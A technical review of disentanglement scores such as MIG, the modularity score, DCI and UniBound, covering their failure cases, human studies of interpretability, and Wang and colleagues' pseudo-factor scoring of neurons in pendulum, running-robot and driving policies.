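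Sepliarskaia and colleagues propose a score, 3CharM, that ignores spare units of this kind. It assigns each unit to the factor it shares the most information with, and scores the unit by the largest entry in its row minus the second largest. It keeps only the best unit for each factor, then divides the total by the sum of the factors' entropies. The copy code scores 1 with any number of extra sum units. A code with ten copies of one factor and none of four others with the same entropy scores 0.2. 3CharM still uses the ordinary information matrix, so correlated factors lower it as they lower MIG.

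Joshi and colleagues want a score to stay the same when a code gains units but recovers the same factors equally well. MIG doesn't, because copying each factor into a second unit lowers it from 1 to 0. But Chen and colleagues designed MIG to penalize duplication, so this is a flaw only if one doesn't care about compactness.

The other scores changed in less intended ways. When every unit was a linear mixture of the factors, DCI's disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to 0.80 with ten, even though the added units were just as mixed. The score stayed near 1 for codes that spread each factor over its own group of units, such as a sine and a cosine. On these codes, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the groups grew from two units to ten, because it can match each factor with only one unit.

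When a code has more numbers than factors, it is also unclear what counts as a unit. In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) assign each factor a block of the code in advance, then test whether that block stays constant when its factor is fixed and the others vary. In their "complement" code for three factors, each block contains copies of the two factors it isn't assigned to. They count this code as not modular, and one version of their measure gives it 0.55. But its DCI disentanglement score is a perfect 1.00, because each number in the code copies exactly one factor.

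The disagreement is mostly about the assignment. The complement code is perfectly modular by Ridgeway and Mozer's definition, and someone could easily label its numbers one by one. Zhang and Sugiyama also report a MIG of 1.00 for this code, but Chen and colleagues' formula should give zero, because each factor appears in two equally informative units. Zhang and Sugiyama's implementation may have compared entries along rows instead of columns.

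### Information held jointly

Let A and B again be independent fair coin tosses, but now let them be the only factors. The code has two units, A XOR B and B. Its information matrix, in bits, is:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: A XOR B | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2: B | 0 | 1 |

A is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value unit 1 has, so unit 1 alone gives no information about A. But the two units together determine A exactly, since A is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The matrix does not show this joint relationship. MIG is 0.5, the average of a gap of 1 for B and 0 for A. The modularity score is undefined for unit 1, whose entries are all zero, and is 1 for unit 2.

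Replacing unit 1 with a coin toss unrelated to either factor leaves the matrix unchanged. The two codes therefore get the same scores, even though the original keeps both factors and the new one loses A completely. Explicitness doesn't distinguish them either. It is 0.75 for both codes because no weighted sum of the units can recover A. Scores computed from one unit at a time can't distinguish the codes, but DCI can if its predictor, which uses all the units together, is flexible enough to learn the XOR rule.

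Partial information decomposition is an attempt to describe such cases in general. It divides what two sources reveal about a factor into four parts:

- redundant information, which either source provides by itself;
- unique information from the first source;
- unique information from the second source;
- synergistic information, which is available only from both together.

In the copy code, the information about size is entirely unique to one unit. If two units each copy size, the information is entirely redundant. In the XOR code, the information about A is entirely synergistic.

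Ordinary mutual information can't always determine the division. The information from each source equals its unique part plus the redundant part, and the information from both together equals the two unique parts plus the redundant and synergistic parts. This gives three equations for four unknowns. In the sum-and-difference code, for example, each unit carries 0.5 bits about size and the two together carry 1 bit. These values are consistent with 0.5 bits of unique information in each unit, but also with 0.5 bits of redundant information, 0.5 bits of synergistic information and no unique information. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) documents many proposed ways to choose, but researchers haven't agreed on one. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) adds to the known difficulties.

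Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, avoid the dispute by using bounds that hold under every definition with non-negative parts. They compare one unit with all the remaining units together, adding the information each side carries about a factor and subtracting the information the whole code carries about it. If the result is positive, at least that much of the information is redundant, and if it is negative, at least that much is synergistic. For A in the XOR code, the result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which detects the bit that neither unit carries alone. With the coin toss in place of unit 1, the result is 0.

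They also propose a score, UniBound, which resembles MIG but subtracts what *all* the other units reveal together:

UniBound = (1/K) Σ_f max_i [I(U_i; F) − I(all other units; F)]₊ / H(F)

The plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Suppose A is the only factor and a code has three units: a copy of A, a coin toss N, and A XOR N. The second and third units together determine A, but neither carries any information about it alone, so MIG is 1 and UniBound is 0.

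Tokui and Sato tested this kind of hidden duplication by appending a rotated copy of the code and gradually reducing the noise in the copy. In an exactly solvable model with five factors, MIG lost only about a tenth of its value as the noise approached zero, while UniBound fell to 0. In trained networks, MIG dropped slightly and UniBound dropped sharply. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores didn't detect the duplication.

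Some networks learned such codes without any interference. Tokui and Sato trained four kinds of VAE on dSprites and Shapes3D, eight times each, and kept the better half of the runs for each score. On dSprites, the FactorVAE had a higher MIG than the β-VAE but a low UniBound, because it spread copies of the same information over several units. The β-TCVAE separated position and scale well, but its information about rotation was synergistic. The scores mostly showed similar trends, so joint coding affected only some comparisons between models.

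### Random codes, and a summary by score

A code unrelated to the factors should score close to 0. Joshi and colleagues tested this with random numbers. MCC rose from about 0.3 with one unit for every ten samples to 0.83 with one for every two, and to 0.95 with as many units as samples. This happens because some of the many random units match a factor well by chance, and MCC is calculated from the best matches. The problem disappears with enough data.

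These high values belong to MCC and shouldn't be quoted against MIG. MIG also rose above zero on random codes when samples were scarce, but Joshi and colleagues count this as only a partial failure. Their verdicts on all four properties are:

| Score | Unaffected by correlated factors | Detects lost factors but not redundant ones | Unaffected by extra units | Near 0 for random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
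| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |

R² is the share of the factors' variance that a regression on all the units explains. It does best in the table, but it can't show whether single units have simple meanings. A regression can undo a linear mixture, so R² is as high for the sum-and-difference code as for the copy code.

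The table omits the 2018 modularity score because Joshi and colleagues instead tested InfoModularity, which combines the entries of a row differently. The small examples above show that the older score also fails with correlated, missing and extra factors or units, but they don't show how large the errors would be in these experiments. The experiments also leave out discrete factors and codes with a random component, so they don't directly cover a VAE trained on dSprites.

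Joshi and colleagues surveyed the scores used in papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields that try to recover the hidden variables behind data. They found 62 papers from major machine-learning venues between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 used mainly MCC, 9 used R², 2 used DCI and none used MIG. So the faults of MCC matter in those fields, but the survey doesn't measure how common MIG is in research on disentanglement.

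Their checklist for anyone reporting a score comes down to this advice:

- Compare the number of units with the number of samples, and distrust MCC if there is more than one unit for every ten samples.
- Compute the same score for a random code of the same size, and report it as a baseline.
- Find out whether the factors are correlated, and whether the code has fewer or more units than there are factors.
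- If the factors are correlated, prefer R².
- If there are more units than factors, use several scores and compare the code with one of matching size.
- Don't expect any score based on pairs to detect a factor that depends on several others jointly.

The baseline is a safer guide than the rule of one unit for every ten samples, which considers only the ratio of units to samples. Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit of √(2 ln *m* / *n*) for the MCC of a random code with *m* units and *n* samples. This limit is 0.48 for 10 units and 20 samples but only 0.08 for 1,000 units and 2,000 samples, although the ratio is the same.

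### The case for the scores

Defenders of these scores can argue that most of the failures come from using them outside the conditions they were designed for. In dSprites, the factors are known, independent and non-redundant. Joshi and colleagues themselves call MCC, R² and DCI's disentanglement score reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many units as factors.

The best support for MIG comes from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, who tried to construct counterexamples to five scores and succeeded with four. The β-VAE score was 0.997 for a code in which each of three units switched at random between two factors. The FactorVAE score was a perfect 1 for three units that were each a weighted sum of the same three factors, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. SAP, which relies on linear predictions, was only 0.32 for a code that stored each factor's fifteenth power in its own unit.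 MIG passed both of their tests, but only as a measure of compactness, so it can still miss a unit that mixes two factors.

Using MIG and the modularity score together closes that gap. If both equal 1, each factor has one unit that determines it completely, and no unit carries information about more than one factor when each factor is considered on its own. If there are also as many units as factors, they match one to one, which is what someone labelling units would want.

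One exception remains. Let A, B and C be independent coin tosses, and let the three units be B, C, and 2A + (B XOR C), whose four values encode both A and (B XOR C). The last unit reveals A completely and nothing about B or C individually. MIG, the modularity score and explicitness are all 1, but the last unit's value changes whenever B or C changes alone. UniBound is only 1/3, because the last unit and C together reveal B, and the last unit and B together reveal C. JEMMIG would also detect the problem, because it counts the extra bit in the unit as impurity. An intervention test, which changes one factor at a time and records which units respond, would detect it too.

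## From a disentanglement score to human understanding

Researchers calculate MIG and the modularity score from a network's units and a list of factors, without asking anyone whether the network makes sense. Treating a high score as a sign of interpretability therefore requires an argument. For a policy that drives a car, it has five premises:

1. The listed factors, such as the car's speed and its distance from the edge of the lane, are ones that people reason with.
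2. Each neuron carries information about only one of them.
3. The score is high when this is true and low when it isn't.
4. A person can read the factor's value from the neuron's output.
5. What the neuron carries drives the policy's output.

If all five hold, someone could look at a few labelled neurons and see why the car turned. The scores themselves cover only a small part of this:

| Premise | Modularity score | MIG | Explicitness |
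|---|---|---|---|
| People reason with the factors | untested | untested | untested |
| Each neuron carries one factor | tested | partly tested | untested |
| The score detects this | needs separate tests | needs separate tests | does not apply |
| A person can read the neuron | untested | untested | partly tested |
| The neuron drives the output | untested | untested | untested |

Every score takes the list of factors as given. If the list included the car's speed multiplied by the number of clouds, a neuron that copied this product would count as perfectly pure.

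Whether a score detects purity depends on the data. Correlated factors can lower MIG even for a perfect code. Joshi and colleagues also found that MIG needs at least about 500 samples to be reliable.

Purity also doesn't make a neuron readable. Suppose a neuron outputs 3, 1, 4 and 2 for four equally likely speeds, from slowest to fastest. The output determines the speed exactly, so both 2018 scores can be perfect, but a person would need a lookup table to read the speed from it. Explicitness doesn't detect the scrambled order either, because it is 0.83 whether the outputs run 3, 1, 4, 2 or 1, 2, 3, 4.

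None of the formulas include the network's output, so they can't show whether a neuron that tracks speed perfectly has any influence on the steering. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a related gap in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They applied sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. By a version of DCI, most features were sensitive to a single concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. Changing the feature most closely tied to one concept often changed several other concepts too, even though the scores suggested it would affect only its own.

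### Rebuilding pictures with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), Ross, Chen and colleagues compared disentanglement scores with human understanding. They knew of no earlier work that had done so. Their participants saw a target picture, the model's current picture, and one slider for each of the model's units. They had to move the sliders until the two pictures were at least 90% alike, but could skip a picture after trying for 30 seconds. People who know that one slider controls size and another controls position should finish faster than people who have to experiment because they can't make sense of the sliders.

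The researchers used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. The five Sinelines factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried three models with five units each: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a "ground-truth" model whose units were the factors themselves.

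| Dataset and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Pictures or curves rebuilt | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

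Within each dataset, people did better with the models that had higher scores, but the size of the improvement didn't match the size of the increase in MIG. On dSprites, the VAE's MIG was only 0.06 higher than the autoencoder's, but people rebuilt more than three times as many pictures. The much larger increase in MIG from 0.09 to 1.00 added only 24 percentage points.

The two VAEs had the same DCI score, but people found the one for dSprites much harder. Interviews with three graduate students suggest a reason. In the dSprites model, two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, so neither controlled horizontal or vertical position alone. In the Sinelines model, slope and height had their own sliders, and only the properties of the wave were mixed. People may therefore care about which factors a model mixes, which an average over units doesn't show. The datasets also differ in other ways,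 so this explanation is tentative.

The experiment included only three models per dataset, and Ross and colleagues chose two of them as clear examples of an understandable model and a confusing one. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would notice a small difference in score, such as the one between the best β-TCVAE and β-VAE in the original MIG experiments (0.53 and 0.50). The researchers also didn't compute the modularity score.

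Another 60 people took a quiz that was closer to reading a single neuron. They used example pictures to decide whether one unit's value was low, medium or high for a given picture. This quiz didn't reliably separate the models. In one version for Sinelines, people answered 81% of the questions correctly for the autoencoder and only 65% for the ground-truth model. The autoencoder's examples were so alike that people could match them by eye without understanding the unit. The ground-truth units for rotation and phase were hard because their lowest and highest values look almost the same, and accuracy fell to around the 33% expected from guessing. Ross and colleagues attribute these results to a fault in the quiz, but the results also show that people can struggle to read a unit that has a perfect disentanglement score.

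A further experiment used the handwritten digits of MNIST, which come without the list of factors needed to compute MIG or DCI. With five units, people rebuilt 38% of the digits with an autoencoder, 40% with a VAE, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with a β-TCVAE. They did best, at 73%, with a β-TCVAE that had also learned from digit labels and let them choose the digit directly. Disentanglement research would predict broadly this order. The true differences may be larger, because the researchers excluded anyone who rebuilt no digits. They kept 88% of the participants for one version of the label-trained model but only 42% for an autoencoder with ten units.

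Ten students also worked through some of these models while thinking aloud. None found the autoencoder comprehensible, and all ten found the label-trained model easier to understand. Eight found the ordinary β-TCVAE more comprehensible than the autoencoder, but students often gave the same unit different labels, such as "diagonal", "rotate" and "4-5-3".

Participants in the slider task change the units and watch the result, so the task covers a unit's effect on the output as well as its meaning. But it works only for models that generate something people can compare with a target. A driving policy, for example, takes in a picture and produces an action, so changing one of its neurons doesn't produce a new picture of the road.

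### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare MIG or the modularity score with human judgement. For policies, Wang and colleagues conducted a ten-person study of driving.

The closest recent test is in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses a different measure of purity. It scores a neuron by how similar the images that activate it are, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly, so it needs no list of factors. In an online study, 71 people were asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. Each of the 1,000 questions received three answers, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two neurons' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, close to chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. If MIG behaves similarly, only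 large differences in it would be meaningful to people. However, the participants judged only whether images belonged together and didn't have to predict anything about the network.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, did ask people for predictions. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models, each feature meant to represent one concept. The 377 participants in the analysis saw images that strongly activated a feature, then either clicked where they thought it would respond in a new image or described it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the models' median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, so features extracted in the same way were easier to locate in some models than in others.

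People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model that came last both for clicking and for agreement between descriptions. Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older kind of test, in which people choose which of two new images activates a unit. Even when the example images carried almost no information about the unit, people chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. A study that relies on confidence ratings or two-way choices can therefore make a network look more interpretable than it is.

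Other recent work uses the word "interpretability" for calculations that involve no human judgement. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) calls its disentanglement measures "interpretability metrics". *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) measures interpretability with LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. It applies them to the same classifiers it uses to compute disentanglement. The interpretability and disentanglement results could agree simply because both depend on how many units those classifiers use.

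### The cost of new concepts

Labelling a neuron gives people a new concept to keep in mind. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much such concepts slow people down. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Each participant saw lists of if-then rules, supposedly from a machine-learning system, that recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

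Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the verdict. The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's conclusion, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often each condition appeared. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly. These are the estimated effects of adding one of each:

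| Addition | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines | Added difficulty (5-point scale), meals | Added difficulty, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One term in each conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| One new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| One repetition of a condition | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

New concepts had by far the largest effect per item added. The effect of repetition on response time wasn't statistically significant. None of the additions had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed. The difficulty ratings mostly followed response times, but people paid a fixed fee may simply prefer questions they can finish quickly.

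People took about 8 seconds longer with the meals and 13 seconds longer with the medicines when the rules used a name for a concept than when they spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to help, but the names may have made the rules harder to scan.

These results suggest that the number of labelled neurons matters to people, but the modularity score is the same for two pure neurons as for two hundred. The comparison with neurons is loose because the concepts in the experiment were arbitrary combinations of conditions, and "speed" or "distance from the lane edge" should be easier to remember. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster.

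### Simulatability

When participants predicted the aliens' recommendations, they were testing the simulatability of the rules. A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output by hand from its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a way to measure how much an explanation contributes to this:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

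If people predict a car's next action correctly 55% of the time without an explanation and 70% of the time with one, the explanation's utility is the difference, 0.15.

Such studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, estimate simulatability without human participants. They train small programs, such as decision trees, to imitate expert neural networks. They then "unfold" every policy into plain Python, so that specialised software doesn't give some types of policy an advantage, and measure its running time and its size in bytes. These measurements follow Zachary Lipton's distinction between the work needed to compute one output and the size of the whole model.

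A policy's total size can differ greatly from the part used for each decision. A full decision tree with ten levels contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them. Trees ran fastest in these experiments, while small neural networks could be more compact. No type of policy offered the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task.

Kohler and colleagues checked their measurements against earlier user studies but did not test people on the new policies. Running time is also an imperfect guide to human effort. A processor can multiply two long decimals almost instantly, but most people find multiplying them much harder than comparing them. Neither measurement depends on whether the inputs mean anything to the reader.

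*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) shows why a model's inputs need to mean something to the reader. In its study, 50 people received a decision tree that imitates a policy for the video game Ms. Pac-Man and had to work out the tree's action in four situations. The tree's inputs were 16 unnamed numbers from a neural network. In one of the paper's examples, the reader checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7. A reader can follow these steps without learning what the policy is responding to. The trees for a moon-landing game are easier to understand because their inputs are physical quantities, such as the craft's vertical speed and angle.

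People may also simulate the tree's behavior instead of the network's, because the tree only imitates the network. For one moon-landing policy, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of situations but earned only 46% of the network's reward.

A policy can be simulatable or disentangled without being both. Suppose a policy has a single neuron that adds the car's sideways offset to its heading error, and the policy steers against the total. If the two factors are independent and equally variable, the neuron's modularity score is 0, yet anyone can calculate the steering by hand. Conversely, a network might have hundreds of neurons that each encode only one factor, but too many connections for anyone to trace.

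The slider experiments are the best evidence from human studies for disentanglement scores. They support using large differences in MIG or DCI to compare small generative models, and the MNIST results suggest that the benefits of disentanglement extend to data without known factors. The experiments give little support for relying on small differences in score, or for using any particular score to measure how well people understand a policy. A direct test would be to show people the labelled neurons of policies with high and low scores, then compare how much the labels improve their predictions of what each policy will do.

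## Scoring the neurons of robot policies

MIG and the modularity score both need a list of factors, but a robot policy has no predefined list. It develops behaviours during training, such as a regular gait or a way of recovering from a slip, and nobody knows beforehand which ones it will learn. Wang and colleagues therefore extract the factors from the trained network. They use decision trees to describe when each neuron responds, and treat the branches of these trees as the factors.

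### From neurons to pseudo-factors

The method distinguishes a policy's observation, such as a camera image, from the state of the world, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane centre. The policy may never receive the state, but a simulator can record it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained policy many times and record the observation, the state, the action and every neuron's response at each time step.
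2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts the response from the state. Each branching point compares a state variable with a threshold, and each leaf predicts a response.
3. List the tree's decision paths. The rules along a path, joined by "and", form what Wang and colleagues call a logic program.
4. For each neuron, train a classifier that works in the other direction and infers the decision path from the response.

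One network that balances a pendulum has a neuron with five paths. Here θ is the pendulum's angle in radians, with 0 as upright, and ω is its clockwise angular velocity:

| Path | Rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | ω ≤ −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.33 < ω ≤ 0.44 |
| 3 | ω > 0.44 and θ ≤ −1.31 |
| 4 | ω > 0.44 and −1.31 < θ ≤ 1.44 |
| 5 | ω > 0.44 and θ > 1.44 |

According to this tree, the neuron distinguishes between positions only while the pendulum swings clockwise. Wang and colleagues interpret the tree's paths as strategies, such as steadying a clockwise swing near the upright position.

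The classifier in the fourth step is for robots in use, whose true state may be unknown. An engineer could use it to look up which rules probably hold, given a neuron's response. These rules were often wrong. Depending on the network, the true state satisfied 24% to 47% of them for the pendulum, 48% to 59% for a running robot and 52% to 62% for a car. The disentanglement scores don't reflect these errors, because they are calculated using the current path from the recorded state, not the classifier.

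To score a policy, Wang and colleagues pool the decision paths of all its neurons. Each path becomes a pseudo-factor, a yes-or-no variable for whether the current state satisfies the path's rules. Each policy therefore has its own list of pseudo-factors. Among the driving policies, one network with eight neurons had 33 paths and another had 44.

Pseudo-factors are rarely independent. Two paths from the same tree can never hold at once, and paths from different trees may be almost identical. In one driving network, for example, "speed at most 7.41" is a path for one neuron and "speed at most 7.45" is a path for another. A neuron that tracks speed will carry information about both, which could make it look entangled even though it encodes only speed. Wang and colleagues added a correction for this problem to both of the 2018 scores.

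### The three scores

Their simplest score is neuron-response variance. It measures how much a neuron's response varies while the state stays on one path:

variance score = average over neurons *i* and their paths *k* of Var(zᵢ / Zᵢ, on path *k*)

Here zᵢ is the neuron's response and Zᵢ scales it by the neuron's range. In practice, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into *N* bins and use the bin number divided by *N* as Zᵢ. A lower variance is better. With ten bins, the variance is 0.0025 if the responses on a path fall equally often into bins 2 and 3, and 0.16 if they fall equally often into bins 1 and 9.

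A regression tree's thresholds are set to make the neuron's responses within each leaf as similar as possible, so the variance score mostly measures how well the tree fits the neuron. It doesn't measure whether the neuron encodes a single variable, and a neuron that mixes speed and position can get an excellent score if its tree uses both.

The other two scores adapt MIG and the modularity score. Let P_m be the path about which a neuron *Z* carries the most information, which serves as the neuron's main factor. For any other path P_k, the calibrated information is

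c(Z, P_k) = I(Z; P_k) − I(Z; P_k; P_m)

The subtracted quantity is the calibration term. It is an interaction information, a measure of how much of what the neuron reveals about P_k is already contained in P_m. With *K* paths in total, the adapted scores are

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(Z_top; P_k) − max c(Z_j, P_k)] / H(P_k)

modularity = average over neurons of 1 − Σ_{k≠m} c(Z, P_k)² / [(K − 1) · I(Z; P_m)²]

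In the first formula, Z_top is the neuron with the most information about P_k, and the maximum covers all the other neurons. (The published formula omits the brackets around the calibrated information, but the derivation in the appendix shows that they belong there.)

The paper's explanation of MIG doesn't fully match this formula. According to the explanation, the score shows how strongly a neuron's response is tied to one path rather than the others, and a neuron correlated with several factors will have a lower MIG. That would be a comparison within a neuron's row of the information matrix, which the modularity score makes. The MIG formula compares different neurons for the same path, so, like the original MIG, it can give a high score to neurons that each encode many paths.

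### How calibration works

By definition, the interaction information I(Z; P_k; P_m) equals I(Z; P_k) − I(Z; P_k | P_m). Substituting this into the formula for calibrated information leaves

c(Z, P_k) = I(Z; P_k | P_m)

This is the information that the neuron adds about P_k for someone who already knows whether P_m holds.

The earlier example of correlated factors shows why this helps. When two units each copy one of two factors that match 90% of the time, MIG is only 0.47 and the modularity score 0.72 without calibration. But once a unit's own factor is known, the unit adds no information about the other factor. The calibrated information between the unit and the other factor is therefore 0, and both scores rise to 1. The mixed code with the same information matrix keeps its low scores because its factors are independent, so calibration removes nothing.

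Wang and colleagues don't compute the calibrated information exactly. The information that *Z* and P_m together carry about P_k can be expanded in two ways:

I(P_m; P_k) + I(Z; P_k | P_m) = I(Z; P_k) + I(P_m; P_k | Z)

Rearranging gives

c(Z, P_k) = I(Z; P_k) − I(P_k; P_m) + I(P_m; P_k | Z)

The last term depends on how likely P_m is given the neuron's response. Wang and colleagues call this distribution "normally inaccessible" and drop the term. Since neither the term nor the calibrated information can be negative, what remains is a lower bound:

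c(Z, P_k) ≥ max(0, I(Z; P_k) − I(P_k; P_m))

The approximation may not have been necessary. The recorded trajectories include the response and the state at every time step, so one could count how often each binned response occurs with each combination of the two paths.

Both adapted scores subtract the calibrated information, so replacing it with a lower bound can make the reported scores higher than the exact formulas would give, but never lower. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of two yes-or-no factors that match 90% of the time, and carries 0.9 bits of information about each. The exact calibrated information about the other factor is 0.47 bits, while the bound is 0.37 bits. If these are the only two factors, the neuron's modularity score is 0.73 with the exact value and 0.83 with the bound. The size of the error in the published scores is unknown.

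The bound does have the advantage of keeping both scores between 0 and 1. If the two factors in the last example were independent, the neuron would carry 0.5 bits about each factor on its own, but a full bit about either factor given the other. The exact formula would then give a modularity score of −3, while the bound would give 0.

Even after calibration, a neuron's modularity score can also fall because the neuron is informative about several of its own paths. Suppose a policy has four neurons with five equally likely paths each, and every neuron's response identifies its current path perfectly and reveals nothing about the other neurons' paths. The trees describe these neurons exactly, but each neuron carries 0.72 bits about its main path and 0.65 calibrated bits about each of its other four, so the modularity score is only 0.83. With two paths per neuron, it would be 1. MIG is 1 in both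 cases, because only one neuron is informative about each path.

### Pendulum and running robot

Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of small network. The fully connected network (FC) has no memory. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM) are standard recurrent networks. ODE-RNN, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) and the neural circuit policy (NCP) use differential equations, or formulas derived from them, to model how neurons change over time. The NCP also has four layers of neurons with sparse connections between them, and they scored the third layer, whose units they call command neurons.

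For the pendulum task, a policy has to hold a pendulum upright with as little force as possible. The policies learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward. Training stopped early if the average reward reached −500. Each policy had four neurons to score, and the results are averages over five random seeds:

| Network | Variance | MIG | Modularity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
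| FC | 0.024 | 0.30 | 0.941 | −489 |
| GRU | 0.033 | 0.28 | 0.910 | −560 |
| LSTM | 0.022 | 0.23 | 0.936 | −468 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.029 | 0.31 | 0.938 | −534 |
| CfC | 0.027 | 0.29 | 0.907 | −489 |
| NCP | 0.024 | 0.37 | 0.955 | −557 |

The NCP has the highest MIG and modularity scores. Its MIG is 0.06 higher than the ODE-RNN's, but NCPs trained from different seeds vary by about as much (0.05). Its lead in modularity is doubtful, because an appendix reports the GRU's score for the same settings as 0.955 instead of 0.910, which is level with the NCP. Higher disentanglement also did not go with better control. The LSTM had the best reward and the lowest MIG, and the NCP missed the target on average.

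The second task uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and earns reward for running forward. It again involved reinforcement learning and five seeds, with ten neurons per policy:

| Network | Variance | MIG | Modularity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.019 | 0.18 | 0.962 | 5,187 |
| GRU | 0.026 | 0.18 | 0.971 | 3,857 |
| LSTM | 0.011 | 0.15 | 0.960 | 4,123 |
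| ODE-RNN | 0.021 | 0.19 | 0.970 | 3,473 |
| CfC | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.963 | 5,195 |
| NCP | 0.011 | 0.22 | 0.979 | 5,823 |

This time the NCP was best in every column, although its lead in MIG (0.03) was smaller than its spread between seeds (0.04). The LSTM's responses were almost as concentrated within each path as the NCP's, but its MIG was the lowest. Wang and colleagues suggest that a given response of an LSTM neuron could not be matched to a single path.

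They also studied two of the NCP's neurons in detail. One responded in a regular cycle that matched the phases of the gait, such as lift-off and touchdown. Another had two branches that they interpreted as failures: the robot's foot landing too early, and the robot flipping forward. To check this, they compared the distance covered after time steps on each branch with the distance covered after all other steps:

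| Time steps | Reward 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Early touchdown" branch | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| All others | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| "Forward flip" branch | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| All others | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues argue that an early touchdown brakes the robot immediately, while a flip first throws it forward and then leaves it in a bad position. The numbers fit this account, but they would also fit a healthy gait, in which speed rises and falls during every stride. After an "early touchdown", the robot was moving faster than usual by the fourth step. Each leaf of the trees also had to cover at least a tenth of the recorded steps, which is a high share for accidents in a policy that runs well.

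### Driving from camera images

In the third task, the policy receives images from a car's front camera and controls the steering and speed to keep the car in its lane. The VISTA simulator generates these images from about two hours of recorded driving. The policies learned from roughly 200,000 images paired with the actions of a controller that knew the car's true state. Wang and colleagues fitted the trees to six state variables: speed, heading, sideways deviation, lengthwise deviation, heading error relative to the lane, and road curvature.

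Each network had eight neurons to score. Performance is the share of the route that the car covered without a crash, over 100 drives of about ten seconds:

| Network | Variance | MIG | Modularity | Paths per neuron | Rules per path | Variables per neuron | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.012 | 0.14 | 0.970 | 4.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.980 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.75 | 0.92 |
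| LSTM | 0.017 | 0.20 | 0.985 | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.38 | 1.00 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.977 | 5.25 | 2.24 | 2.75 | 0.42 |
| CfC | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.968 | 5.50 | 2.43 | 3.00 | 0.99 |
| NCP | 0.007 | 0.39 | 0.977 | 4.12 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.00 |

In the driving task, the NCP's MIG is twice that of the next best network, a much clearer lead than in the other tasks. But the driving results have no measure of spread, and the average numbers of paths match the trees that the paper prints for a single network of each kind, which suggests that only one network of each design was scored. Because MIG can depend heavily on the random seed, one network per design can't show how much of the lead comes from the design.

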